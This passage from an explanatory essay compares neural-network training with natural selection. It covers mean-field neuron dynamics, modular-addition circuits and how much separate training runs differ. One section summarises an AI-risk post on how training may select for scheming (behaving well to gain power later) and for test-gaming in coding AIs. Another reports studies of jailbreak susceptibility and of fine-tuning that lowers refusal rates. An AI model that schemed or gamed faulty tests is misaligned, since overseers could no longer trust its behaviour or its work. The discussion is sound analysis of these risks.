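Barzdukas and colleagues built language models that come close to the fixed-policy case. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on the answers of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. The model learned to respond as each character about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Afterward, it responded as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions.

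In another experiment, the training examples came from three policies, each of which answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions, the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. After further training on 2026 questions, it used the 2026 policy 96% of the time.

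The 2026 policy was a small minority at first. It had no advantage over the 2025 policy on 2025 questions, because both answered them, but it was the only one of the three policies that answered 2026 questions. When the questions changed, it served as standing variation inside a single parameter vector. A model's weights can thus encode alternatives that it rarely uses. But the researchers put these alternatives there deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces similar ones.

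No policy answered questions labelled 2027, and accuracy on them stayed at zero throughout. This is consistent with the rule that a missing variant never appears, but doesn't test it, because training never rewarded answers to those questions. Gradient updates can also change the policies, whereas they are fixed in the replicator equation.

### The length of the list

For a fixed list of variants with a single loss, the population is incidental. One parameter vector can shift weight from HEAD to TAIL without a ladder of intermediate variants, just as copying does, and with the right parameters it follows the same path. But the vector needs a weight for TAIL from the start, so someone or something must first put TAIL on the list.

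Storing a share for each variant is easy when the list is short, but a stretch of DNA only 100 bases long has 4^100 possible sequences, or about 10^60, which is far too many. An evolving population stores only the sequences its members carry, and mutation adds new ones. A neural network can avoid the long list by changing the variants themselves as well as their weights. Training does both to the neurons in a hidden layer, even without any rule for copying or deleting them.

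## Is a wide neural network a population of neurons?

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron turns the input into a number, and the network's output is the sum or average of these numbers. Swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change the output, so what the network computes depends only on how many neurons have each setting of the weights, which is also how biologists describe a population. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, count four independent papers that proposed analysing training in these terms within about a month in 2018.

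### One term per neuron and one per pair

One of those papers, by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, writes the output for an input x as an average over N neurons. Let θ_i be the list of weights that belong to neuron i, and σ(x; θ_i) that neuron's contribution. If the loss is the average squared error, expanding the square gives

loss = average of y² + 2 × average of V(θ_i) + average of U(θ_i, θ_j)

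Here V(θ) is minus the average of y · σ(x; θ) over the data, so it is low for a neuron whose contribution tends to match the target y. U(θ, θ′) is the average of σ(x; θ) · σ(x; θ′), so it is high for two neurons that respond alike. The last average runs over all pairs, including each neuron paired with itself.

Suppose the target is y = |x| and the only inputs are −1 and 1, so the correct output is always 1. Each neuron has one weight w and outputs wx if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron with a positive weight responds only to x = 1, and one with a negative weight only to x = −1. Four neurons with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 give an average output of 0.75 at x = 1 and 0.25 at x = −1, so the loss is (0.25² + 0.75²)/2 = 0.3125.

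The formula gives the same result. The average of y² is 1, and V is −0.5 for every neuron. U is 0.5 for two neurons on the same side of zero and 0 for two on opposite sides, and 10 of the 16 ordered pairs are on the same side. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.3125 = 0.3125.

Because of the pair term, a neuron's usefulness depends on the other neurons. Its potential Ψ is V plus the average of U between it and every neuron in the network. The lower the potential, the more the loss would fall if the network had slightly more neurons of that kind. In the example, the three positive neurons each have a potential of −0.125 and the negative one has −0.375. The negative neuron is more useful because it is the only one that responds to x = −1. This resembles frequency-dependent fitness that favours rare types.

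### Neurons that travel

Gradient descent moves each neuron down the slope of the potential at its own position. At first the negative neuron's weight changes three times as fast as the others. Training ends with the three positive weights at 4/3 and the negative weight at −4, where the loss is zero.

With very many neurons and very small steps, we can replace the list of neurons by a smooth density ρ over all possible weight settings. This description is the mean-field limit. Apart from a factor for the learning rate, the density follows

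∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

In words, the density in a region changes only because neurons cross its boundary. None appear or disappear.

This equation is also a form of steepest descent on the loss, but it measures distance differently from the replicator equation. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions of neurons is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that can be achieved by pairing each neuron in one with a neuron in the other. Steepest descent under this distance is called a Wasserstein flow. Moving one of the four neurons from 1 to −1 gives an average squared distance of 2²/4, or 1. If the lone negative neuron were at −100 and one of the others moved there, the average squared distance would be 101²/4, or about 2,550. Under the Fisher–Rao metric, both changes have the same length, because length depends only on the variants' shares and not on how far apart the variants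 are.

The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of ρ, so it has no local minima worse than the best one. Training a wide network may still fail to find the best solution because, as Mei and colleagues explain, a neuron can't jump from one place to another. If all the neurons stay within two separate regions, the fraction in each region remains constant. In the example, three quarters of the neurons stay positive throughout training, however many neurons there are.

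They compared the equation with training runs. A network of 800 neurons learned to distinguish two kinds of random points, both centred on zero but one more widely scattered. The equation closely predicted how the neurons' weights spread out during training. Another test used neurons whose response dips before it rises. SGD ended with a low loss from one starting distribution and a high loss from another, and the equation predicted both results.

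In this theory, the number of neurons hardly matters once it is much larger than the number of weights per neuron. Widening the network further leaves its training path nearly the same and doesn't require more training examples. In contrast, enlarging an evolving population can move it out of the single-walker regime.

### How widely the neurons must start

Suppose all four neurons in the example start at 1. The output is correct at x = 1 but 0 at x = −1, so the loss is 0.5. No neuron responds to x = −1, so the error there does not affect any weight and training stops. The potential is 0 at the existing neurons and lower, −0.5, at −1, but there is no neuron at −1. A Wasserstein flow stops when the slope is zero wherever there are neurons, even if an empty region has a lower potential.

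Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, give conditions under which training can't get stuck in this way. One is that scaling up a neuron's weights scales up its contribution by a fixed power. For example, doubling both the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron quadruples its contribution. (For ReLU networks, the proof uses a slightly different way of storing the weights.)

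The other condition is that, at the start of training, every path from near the origin to far away must pass through a place where there are neurons. If each neuron has two weights, a closed ring of neurons around the origin is enough. A finite number of points can't form a closed ring, so a real network can only approximate this condition. Training may stretch the ring but never breaks it, so there are always neurons in every direction from the origin. If a larger contribution from some direction would lower the loss, the neurons there can grow.

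For sigmoid neurons, whose response levels off at both ends, Chizat and Bach use a different starting distribution, in which all outgoing weights are zero and the incoming weights cover every possible value.

Under these conditions, if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Chizat and Bach assume convergence, and their theorem doesn't give the time or the number of neurons required. In their examples, a few spare neurons or particles were enough. When a ReLU network with four neurons generated the training data, a network with five neurons failed to match it, but networks with 10 and 100 succeeded. In a signal-processing problem with five hidden spikes, six particles failed and 10 succeeded.

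Chizat and Bach also tried fixing the particles' positions and training only how much each one contributed, which is much closer to selection among a fixed list of variants. The number of particles needed then grew exponentially with the dimension. When the particles could move, slightly more than the minimum number was enough. This is a strong reason to prefer moving neurons to a long list of fixed ones, although the test problems were artificial.

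The condition on starting positions does resemble a need for variation. If the neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a network of 800 neurons behaves like a single neuron. Random starting weights act somewhat like standing variation. Plain gradient descent uses this variation but has no rule for replenishing it.

The main difference is that a neuron only needs a downhill path to a useful setting and doesn't have to start near one. Unlike the sticklebacks, which brought the useful allele with them, a network usually develops its useful neurons during training.

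Adding random noise to every weight at each step reduces the dependence on the starting positions, much as mutation would. Mei and colleagues prove that with such noise and a penalty on large weights, a wide network gets close to the best loss from almost any smooth starting distribution. The number of steps this takes doesn't depend on the number of neurons, but it may grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron.

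### What the neurons lack

The neurons in a wide network meet only the first of Lewontin's three conditions, variation, because ordinary training doesn't copy neurons. When a neuron's weights are poor, training changes them instead of removing the neuron.

Neurons also share one loss because they contribute to one output. In this respect they are more like the cells of one animal than like animals competing for food. In the four-neuron example, the positive neurons alone can't reduce the loss below 0.5, and neither can the negative one. When the negative neuron grows to −4, it makes up for the lack of other negative neurons and takes nothing away from the positive ones.

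Their effects on one another are also symmetric, since U(θ, θ′) equals U(θ′, θ), so they can't cycle as strategies do in rock–paper–scissors.

### Adding births and deaths

In 2019 a group that included two of the researchers behind the mean-field picture gave the neurons a form of reproduction. Rotskoff, Jelassi and colleagues (2019), in *Global convergence of neuron birth-death dynamics*, changed the equation to

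∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ) − α(Ψ − Ψ̄)ρ

where Ψ̄ is the average potential and α sets the rate of births and deaths. The first term moves neurons as before. The second is the replicator equation, with −αΨ as the fitness.

In practice, the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step and then calculates each neuron's potential, Ψ. Over a short time Δt, it deletes a neuron whose potential is above the average, Ψ̄, or duplicates one whose potential is below it, with probability 1 − e^(−α|Ψ − Ψ̄|Δt). It then deletes or duplicates neurons at random until the network returns to its original size. This adds little computation, because a neuron's potential is its outgoing weight multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and backpropagation has already calculated that slope.

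In the four-neuron example, the average potential is −0.1875, so the algorithm tends to delete positive neurons and duplicate the negative one. Replacing one positive neuron with a copy of the negative one immediately cuts the loss from 0.3125 to 0.25. Gradient descent then takes about half as long to reduce the loss to 0.01.

Rotskoff and colleagues prove that the loss falls at a rate proportional to

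average squared slope + α × variance of the potential

The second part is again the variance rule for selection. With α = 1, it makes the loss in the example fall a quarter faster at the start. It matters most when every neuron is at a point with zero slope, where gradient descent stops but births and deaths continue as long as some neurons have a lower potential than others.

They also prove that if the starting distribution covers every possible weight setting and the dynamics converge, the limit is a global minimum. The proof doesn't need Chizat and Bach's scaling condition, but it requires a broader starting distribution than theirs.

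The theory is more precise when particles don't interact and each has its own fixed loss, as in a population whose members don't affect one another's fitness. With births and deaths alone, the average excess loss eventually shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, because reaching the exact minimum requires a particle already there. Travel alone can leave particles stuck in worse minima. With both, births and deaths move most of the weight into the best valley, and travel then takes it to the bottom exponentially fast.

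However, the earlier stage can take a very long time. For particles with d parameters, the upper bound on the time needed to reach an error of ε grows as ε^(−(d+2)/2). With 10 parameters, halving the error multiplies that bound by 64.

In a finite network, births and deaths also add random error, much like genetic drift. With n neurons, the error is proportional to √(α/n), so raising α indefinitely wouldn't keep speeding up training. The error fades as the neurons' potentials become equal.

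Rotskoff and colleagues tested the method on two small problems. In one, a network of bell-shaped units had to reproduce a curve made of three bell curves. From a good start, gradient descent succeeded but was much slower than the version with births and deaths. When all the units started near −2, both methods failed in the time allowed. Copying could only produce more units near −2, but the network also needed some near 2.

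A third version solved this by replacing some deleted units with new ones drawn from a broad random distribution. As in continual backpropagation, the new units started with an outgoing weight of zero.

In the other test, a network of 50 ReLU neurons learned to imitate one with 10. Births and deaths sped up training both with and without new random neurons. These experiments illustrate the theory well, but they are too small to show whether the method would help a modern network.

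### Travel and reallocation

Gradient descent changes a distribution by travel, which moves neurons to new settings, while birth–death dynamics change it by reallocation, which shifts weight between settings that neurons already occupy, however far apart they are. The table shows the final loss for versions of the four-neuron example, ignoring chance.

| Starting weights | Travel only | Copying and deletion only | Both |
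|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, −1, with weights limited to between −2 and 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, travel is enough because the negative neuron can grow to −4. In the second row, it must stop at −2, so the network needs another neuron on that side, and only copying provides one. In the third row, no neuron is negative at the start, so neither process can help. Adding new random neurons would bring the loss to zero there too.

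Most networks have adjustable outgoing weights, which let a neuron's contribution grow in much the same way. A neuron whose outgoing weight doubles contributes as much as two copies of the original. If a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight that starts equal to its outgoing weight, the two stay equal during training. Its contribution then grows at a rate proportional to its current size, as weights stored as squares do. Ordinary training can therefore shift influence between neurons without copying any of them.

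Copying a neuron also has the drawback that the copy never diverges from the original under ordinary gradient descent, because both have the same weights and receive the same gradient. Copies of an organism, by contrast, can acquire different mutations. In effect, copying a neuron doubles its outgoing weight and loses the neuron that the copy replaced.

For a network with one very wide hidden layer, copying seems incidental when neurons can grow freely, because training reaches a global minimum without it under Chizat and Bach's conditions. Having many different neurons does matter, because training can fail to solve part of the problem if the neurons start with too little spread.

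### Finite and deep networks

The mean-field limit describes networks with infinitely many neurons. Mei and colleagues' bound on the error for finite networks grows exponentially with training time, so it is of little use for long runs. Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* that in very wide networks with m neurons, this error stays proportional to 1/√m at any finite time. If the limiting network fits the training data perfectly, the error eventually becomes smaller than that. However, the proof excludes ReLU neurons and gives no guarantee for a network of a particular width.

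How far neurons move during training depends on how the network scales their contributions. In the mean-field picture, the network divides the sum of the contributions by m. If it divides by √m instead, very wide networks can learn while each neuron barely moves from its random starting point. Researchers call this lazy training. As Chewi and colleagues explain, such a network behaves almost like a linear model, so it does not learn by moving neurons to useful settings.

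Practical training methods can also change how neurons move. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) analyses dropout, in which each neuron stays on with probability q at each step. A neuron then moves in only a fraction q of the steps, but its steps are 1/q times as long. With a learning rate of 0.1 and q = 0.5, for instance, each neuron skips half the steps and has an effective learning rate of 0.2 in the rest.

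As networks get wider, the result depends on how the learning rate and q change with width. If the learning rate shrinks much faster than q, the neurons follow a smooth Wasserstein flow, sometimes with an added penalty. This penalty is the effect of dropout that theorists have studied most, but Chizat and colleagues find that it remains only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/width, a scaling they consider impractical. If the learning rate and q shrink together while many neurons remain active at each step, each neuron stays still for a random time and then jumps.

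Such a jump could carry a neuron across a narrow gap that a smooth flow can't cross. Dropout would also separate the identical copies in the birth–death method, because it switches each one on and off independently. But dropout doesn't create or remove neurons, so the jumps are still a form of travel.

Depth is a more serious obstacle, since all these results are for a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, a neuron's signal passes through other nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. The output is then no longer an average of separate contributions, and the loss doesn't split into terms for single neurons and pairs. A neuron also has a separate outgoing weight for each neuron in the next layer, so the number of weights that describe it grows with the width. Theory for deep networks is still being developed. Chizat and colleagues call the behaviour of very deep residual networks,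 in which each layer adds a correction to its input, an active topic. Until such work covers the networks that developers train, comparing the neurons in those networks to the particles in a Wasserstein flow is an analogy.

For transformers, the design behind most language models, some theorists treat tokens (the pieces of text being processed), rather than neurons, as the particles. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, lists both tokens and parameters among the "populations" through which large models move information. In a simplified model that Chewi and colleagues describe, each layer moves the tokens closer together, and from almost any starting positions they eventually gather at a single point. The tokens move while the transformer processes one text with its weights fixed, so this account describes what a trained network does with its input, not how training changes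 the network.

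## Do rival solutions compete inside one network?

A variant inside a network could also be a whole method of solving the task. If a network starts with traces of several methods, and training strengthens some while others fade, the process looks a lot like selection. The clearest example is modular addition, in which a network learns to add two numbers and output the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. With p = 7, the answer to 3 + 5 is 1, because dividing 8 by 7 leaves 1.

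### Many circles at the start, a few at the end

A network can add numbers modulo p by placing them around a circle and adding their angles. With p = 7, each number t sits at t/7 of a full turn. So 3 is at 3/7 and 5 is at 5/7, which add up to one full turn plus 1/7, the position of 1. Doubling every angle works just as well. That puts 3 at 6/7 and 5 at 10/7, which add up to two full turns plus 2/7, the new position of 1.

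A circle's frequency is the number that multiplies the angles. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so for an odd prime p there are (p − 1)/2 different circles, or 29 when p = 59.

Before training, the network represents each number by an embedding, a list of random values. Together, these embeddings are a mixture of all the frequencies, as a sound is a mixture of tones, so every circle is faintly present from the start. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked the strength of each circle during training. The experiments used strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, so a circle lasts only if the gradient keeps restoring it. Three to five circles survived, and the rest shrank almost to nothing.

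To find out what determines which circles survive, they ran training 50 times for each of 10 fixed sets of starting embeddings, varying the rest of the network and the training data. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. When they changed one circle's strength before training, it survived nearly every time if it started far stronger than the others, and rarely if it started far weaker. A circle's growth over the first few steps also mattered. A simple classifier that used initial strength and early growth separated the circles that survived from those that didn't with 83.8% accuracy.

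"Survival of the fittest" is a slightly misleading name for this. When p is prime, all the circles are equally useful, because multiplying every number by the same factor turns one circle into another without changing the rule of addition. A circle that starts strong is therefore like a variant that starts out common, not one that leaves more offspring. A circle's early growth is closer to what biologists mean by fitness.

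Circles can also differ in usefulness if some frequencies are stronger in the inputs than others. In an experiment in *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the inputs contained waves at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them one at a time, starting with the strongest.

### Survivors that need one another

Ding and colleagues found that networks with larger embeddings kept more circles, and compared this to an ecosystem with more resources. But the surviving circles also depend on one another. Suppose a network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct position, so that the right answer scores 1. With p = 59 and only frequency 1, the two neighbouring answers score 0.994. Under frequency 8, different wrong answers come close, so averaging the scores from the two circles lowers the highest wrong score to 0.84. Adding frequency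 13 lowers it to 0.61.

The trained networks behaved in the same way. A network with all but one circle removed could not do the task. With two circles left, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

Ding and colleagues then tried to describe the circles' growth with Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. In these equations, the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their numbers. The fit looked nearly perfect, but when the researchers used the equations to predict a whole training run, errors quickly built up and the predictions became unstable. A simpler linear equation worked well. In it, each circle's rate of change is a constant plus a weighted sum of all the circles' strengths. Some pairs of circles helped each other and others competed.

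The success of the linear equation counts against a close parallel with selection. Under the replicator equation, a variant can't grow from zero, but in the linear equation the constant or the other circles can make an absent circle grow. Something similar happened when the researchers built embeddings with two strong circles and made the rest very weak. Training sometimes strengthened one of the weak circles instead of keeping both strong ones.

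### A separate race in each neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, looked at the same task one neuron at a time. A neuron's incoming weights are a mixture of waves, and so are its outgoing weights. For each frequency, let α be the strength of the incoming wave, β the strength of the outgoing one, and D the mismatch between their phases (the positions of their peaks). For neurons that square their input, while all the weights are small,

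dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

Training also pushes D towards zero, so a frequency grows faster as its two waves line up. The frequency that starts with the largest waves and the smallest mismatch comes to dominate the neuron.

A small lead can grow large. If D is zero and α is √2 times β, then under both equations a wave grows at a rate proportional to the square of its strength. With a suitable unit of time, dβ/dt = β², and two frequencies whose β values start at 1 and 1.1 reach 10 and 110 after 0.9 units. Under the replicator equation, two equally fit variants that started at 1 and 1.1 would keep that ratio.

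He and colleagues describe this as competition, but their equations contain no interaction between frequencies. Each frequency grows at a rate that depends only on its own strengths and phases, so removing one would not speed up another. Weight decay later removes most of the slower-growing frequencies. In a run trained on three quarters of the number pairs, the network first memorised those pairs, with weaker frequencies still mixed into each neuron. Weight decay then trimmed these frequencies, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

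All 11 frequencies possible with p = 23 survived in at least one of the network's 512 neurons. If each frequency is equally likely to win in each neuron, the probability that a particular one wins in none is about 10⁻²¹. The difference from the earlier result may come from the design of the networks. In Ding and colleagues' networks, all the neurons shared the same embeddings, so a circle that faded from the embeddings faded for every neuron. In He and colleagues' main experiments, each neuron had its own weight for every input number.

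Here too, the winners jointly produce the answer. Each neuron contributes a noisy signal for the right answer, and most of the noise cancels when the neurons' phases are evenly spread. For 3 + 5 with p = 23, the remaining error boosts 6 and 10, the doubles of the two inputs, but each by only half as much as the correct answer, 8, is boosted.

A neuron doesn't always settle on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves this for a network with a single ReLU neuron. If the neuron responds only to 0 + 0 and its outgoing weights count against the right answer, training reduces its response until it responds to nothing. It then stays dead, with all the frequencies equally strong. From other starting points, the neuron stays active but memorises a single sum. Random starting weights have some chance of leading to each outcome,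 but the proof doesn't show how large that chance is. The result rules out a general law that single neurons settle on one frequency, but it doesn't contradict the observations on wide networks.

### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019, is an older form of the idea that a network's starting weights already contain the winning solutions. It holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone. To find such a "winning ticket", researchers train the full network, prune the least important weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and train them again. Later researchers proposed a stronger version, in which some subnetworks perform well without any training.

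Ding and colleagues point out that finding a winning ticket requires training and pruning, whereas the strength of each circle can be calculated before training. In the work of He and colleagues, "lottery ticket" means something smaller, the initial strengths and phases of one frequency in one neuron.

A reader of *Optimisation* suggested that gradient descent selects among circuits already present in the random weights. This is partly true in modular addition. But the original lottery ticket hypothesis is only about what a subnetwork can do when trained alone, so it doesn't show that the subnetwork outcompeted the other weights. Its winning tickets are also only good starting points for learning, not solutions that already work. The stronger version of the hypothesis is closer to standing variation, because it says that the random network already contains a working subnetwork.

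### Strategies with shared parts

Frequencies are easy to count as separate variants because they can be separated cleanly using mathematics, but other strategies overlap. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model had to label the third image.

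One strategy is to find the image in the sequence that matches the third image and copy its label. Another is to remember the third image's label from training, find that label in the sequence and copy it. When the two labels were swapped so that the strategies gave different answers, the model mostly gave the matching image's label early in training, but later gave the label it had memorized. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

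The switch between strategies happened in the first layer, and both strategies used nearly the same second layer, which did the copying. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved much as before, except for those from the very start of training. They also found that the first strategy couldn't emerge quickly on its own and needed the slower development of the second. Bacterial strains can also compete or help each other, but one strain doesn't turn into another by changing half its parts, so this switch differs from one variant displacing another.

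### Cognitive patterns

Some writers on AI risk describe an AI's motives in terms of selection. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, treats an AI's decisions as the product of "cognitive patterns", computations inside the AI that affect its actions. One example is a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab nearby trash. If training rewards grabbing trash, this circuit gains influence, meaning the AI's actions come to depend on it more.

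The model predicts that training will favour patterns whose behaviour increases their own influence. Suppose a coding AI is rewarded for passing tests, a few of which are faulty. Training will strengthen a pattern that aims at passing tests more than one that aims at correct code, because correct code will fail the faulty tests.

However, AIs with very different motives can earn the same reward. An AI might want reward for its own sake. It might want power later and behave well in training to get it, which the author calls scheming. Or it might have a mix of habits that happens to score well. If all three lead to the same behaviour in training, selection on behaviour can't distinguish between them. The author therefore adds "implicit priors", such as training's tendency to favour simpler or faster computations, and compares the combined model to Bayesian updating.

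The post argued that scheming is more likely because many different long-term goals would lead an AI to scheme. One commenter objected that such counting means nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. This is right, because a long list of possible goals gives no information about how often training produces each. Another commenter pointed out that developers also shape motives directly with text, for example by training an AI on documents about itself. The author answered that the post's model could cover this as a more complicated kind of selection, but that makes the model less specific.

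Habryka, another commenter, objected that the model leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and changes them. In May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* accepted this objection and said that reflection might be the main cause of an AI's motives. It added that much of human motivation comes from cultural evolution, and that the same may become true of AIs.

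The most important complaint for the comparison with evolution is that the post's terms are vague. One reader asked for definitions of "cognitive pattern", "influence" and "selection" in terms of neurons and weights. The post suggests measuring a pattern's influence by disabling it and seeing how much the AI's actions change, but only as an illustration. The image-labelling model shows why a definition is hard to give. Disabling its second layer would disable both strategies, so the test wouldn't reveal how much influence each had.

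The author also discusses a case where the order of events matters, in which an AI caught cheating in one way early in training may never try cheating again, even if a subtler way would earn more reward. The author concedes that the proposed model won't be very helpful if much of training works like this. A population might still contain members that cheat, and selection could favour them once subtler cheating earned more reward, whereas a single AI that has stopped trying to cheat gives training no cheating to reward.

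### Strengthening without copying

Competing solutions inside a network meet Lewontin's condition of variation. They also differ in how much training strengthens them, which resembles differential fitness. But they have no offspring, so the condition of heredity can't apply. A circle resembles its state one step earlier because the same circle has persisted, not through inheritance.

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about the brain. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, reviewed theories in which the brain selects among its own connections or groups of neurons. They judged most of these theories "selectionist but not truly Darwinian" because they include no way to pass information to copies that can themselves vary. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that evolution in the strict sense requires repeated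 rounds of variation and selection. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places selectionist theories halfway between hill-climbing and evolutionary search.

*Evolvable Neuronal Paths* defends a looser view of natural selection, in which nothing has to serve as a template for its own copies. It describes an algorithm in which paths of activity through a network become more or less probable, and it counts a rise in a path's probability as multiplication.

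The looser view seems reasonable for a fixed list of solutions, since doubling a weight can have the same effect as doubling the number of copies. But the two differ when a solution needs to improve. Doubling a circle's strength doesn't create a second circle, so the gradient can't change the circle and also keep the old version. The 512-neuron network does contain an average of about 47 neurons for each frequency, but each neuron reached its frequency through its own race, and none descends from another.

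## How much do repeated training runs differ, and does choosing among them matter?

Unlike a solution inside a network, a whole trained model can have many offspring, because a developer can copy its weights and train each copy further. A developer can also repeat a training run with several seeds and keep one of the resulting models. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and data order. Choosing the best model helps only if the models differ, and the benefit lasts only if the difference carries over to whatever the developer builds next.

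### Similar scores, different answers

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Within each size, only the seed varied. In 48 of the 50 runs, accuracy on multiple-choice tests stayed close to the average for that size. In the other two, both at the largest size, the loss suddenly jumped during training and the models ended up clearly worse.

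Runs with nearly equal scores still gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training it was about 0.5, which means that on a test with four equally popular options, two models would pick the same option on about 62% of the questions. Averaging several runs is useful because they disagree in this way.

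Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the same models' next-word probabilities differ between seeds. For about the first 16 steps, every model gives all words roughly equal probability. From then until about step 256, the models learn how common each word is, and they become much more alike because these frequencies are the same for all of them. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they begin to use context and quickly grow apart, even though every model's predictions keep improving. After that, they slowly become more alike again.

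Runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs of the smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had started. The remaining differences were greatest for rare words and for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The trend with size suggests that seeds matter less for the ordinary predictions of very large models, but the largest models tested had 410 million parameters, far fewer than the models that companies release.

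### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Two runs can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in one skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the 40-digit sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model per size would see the ability appear abruptly, at a size that depends partly on luck.

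They found the same split in grammar. Their models learned to turn statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?" The question examples in training fit two rules. The correct rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for a sentence like "My unicorn that doesn't sing does move." Among 80 six-layer models trained on the same mixture of sentences, most followed the correct rule every time, and some followed the wrong one every time. Since both rules fit the training questions, those examples gave no basis for preferring one group of models to the other.

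In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a real language model, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They randomised its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, and the others scored 25% or more. This is weaker evidence, since the copies shared most of their starting weights and guessing would score 25%. The copies' losses on ordinary training text did not split into two groups, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed the difference.

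### What a model inherits

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of a model's pattern of refusals comes from its pretraining run. They started with 75 base models of a billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They then put two copies of each base model through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. For each of the 150 models this produced, they recorded how often it refused each item in a shared test. They then correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise.

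| What two models share besides the safety training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Even unrelated models agree fairly well, because they had the same safety training and some items are harder than others for every model. Sharing a pretraining run adds 0.173 to this baseline correlation, while sharing the data adds only 0.032. Models with a common base are so similar that Chang and colleagues call them identical twins. They matched each model to its twin's pretraining run in all 75 cases, using only its pattern of refusals.

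The resemblance comes from the weights, not the seed. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with the originals and with each other. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out arithmetic are enough to produce a different model. A developer who wants to keep a variant therefore has to save its weights, because the seed won't reliably reproduce it.

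The data matters more for how often a model refuses than for which items it refuses. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall refusal rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%, though all three estimates are very uncertain. None of the models had more than a billion parameters. Chang and colleagues also cite earlier work on a different kind of model and task, in which the seed of the later training mattered more than that of pretraining, so the pattern may be specific to refusals.

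Later training can still change the overall rate considerably. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions with five seeds per setting, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of that gap may be noise in the test, because scores also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly.

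Other traits hardly vary at all. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, each with a different seed. All three versions reasoned in Greek, but their average test scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. They estimated that they would need about 11 runs of each method to detect the largest of those effects, and about 40 to detect one half that size.

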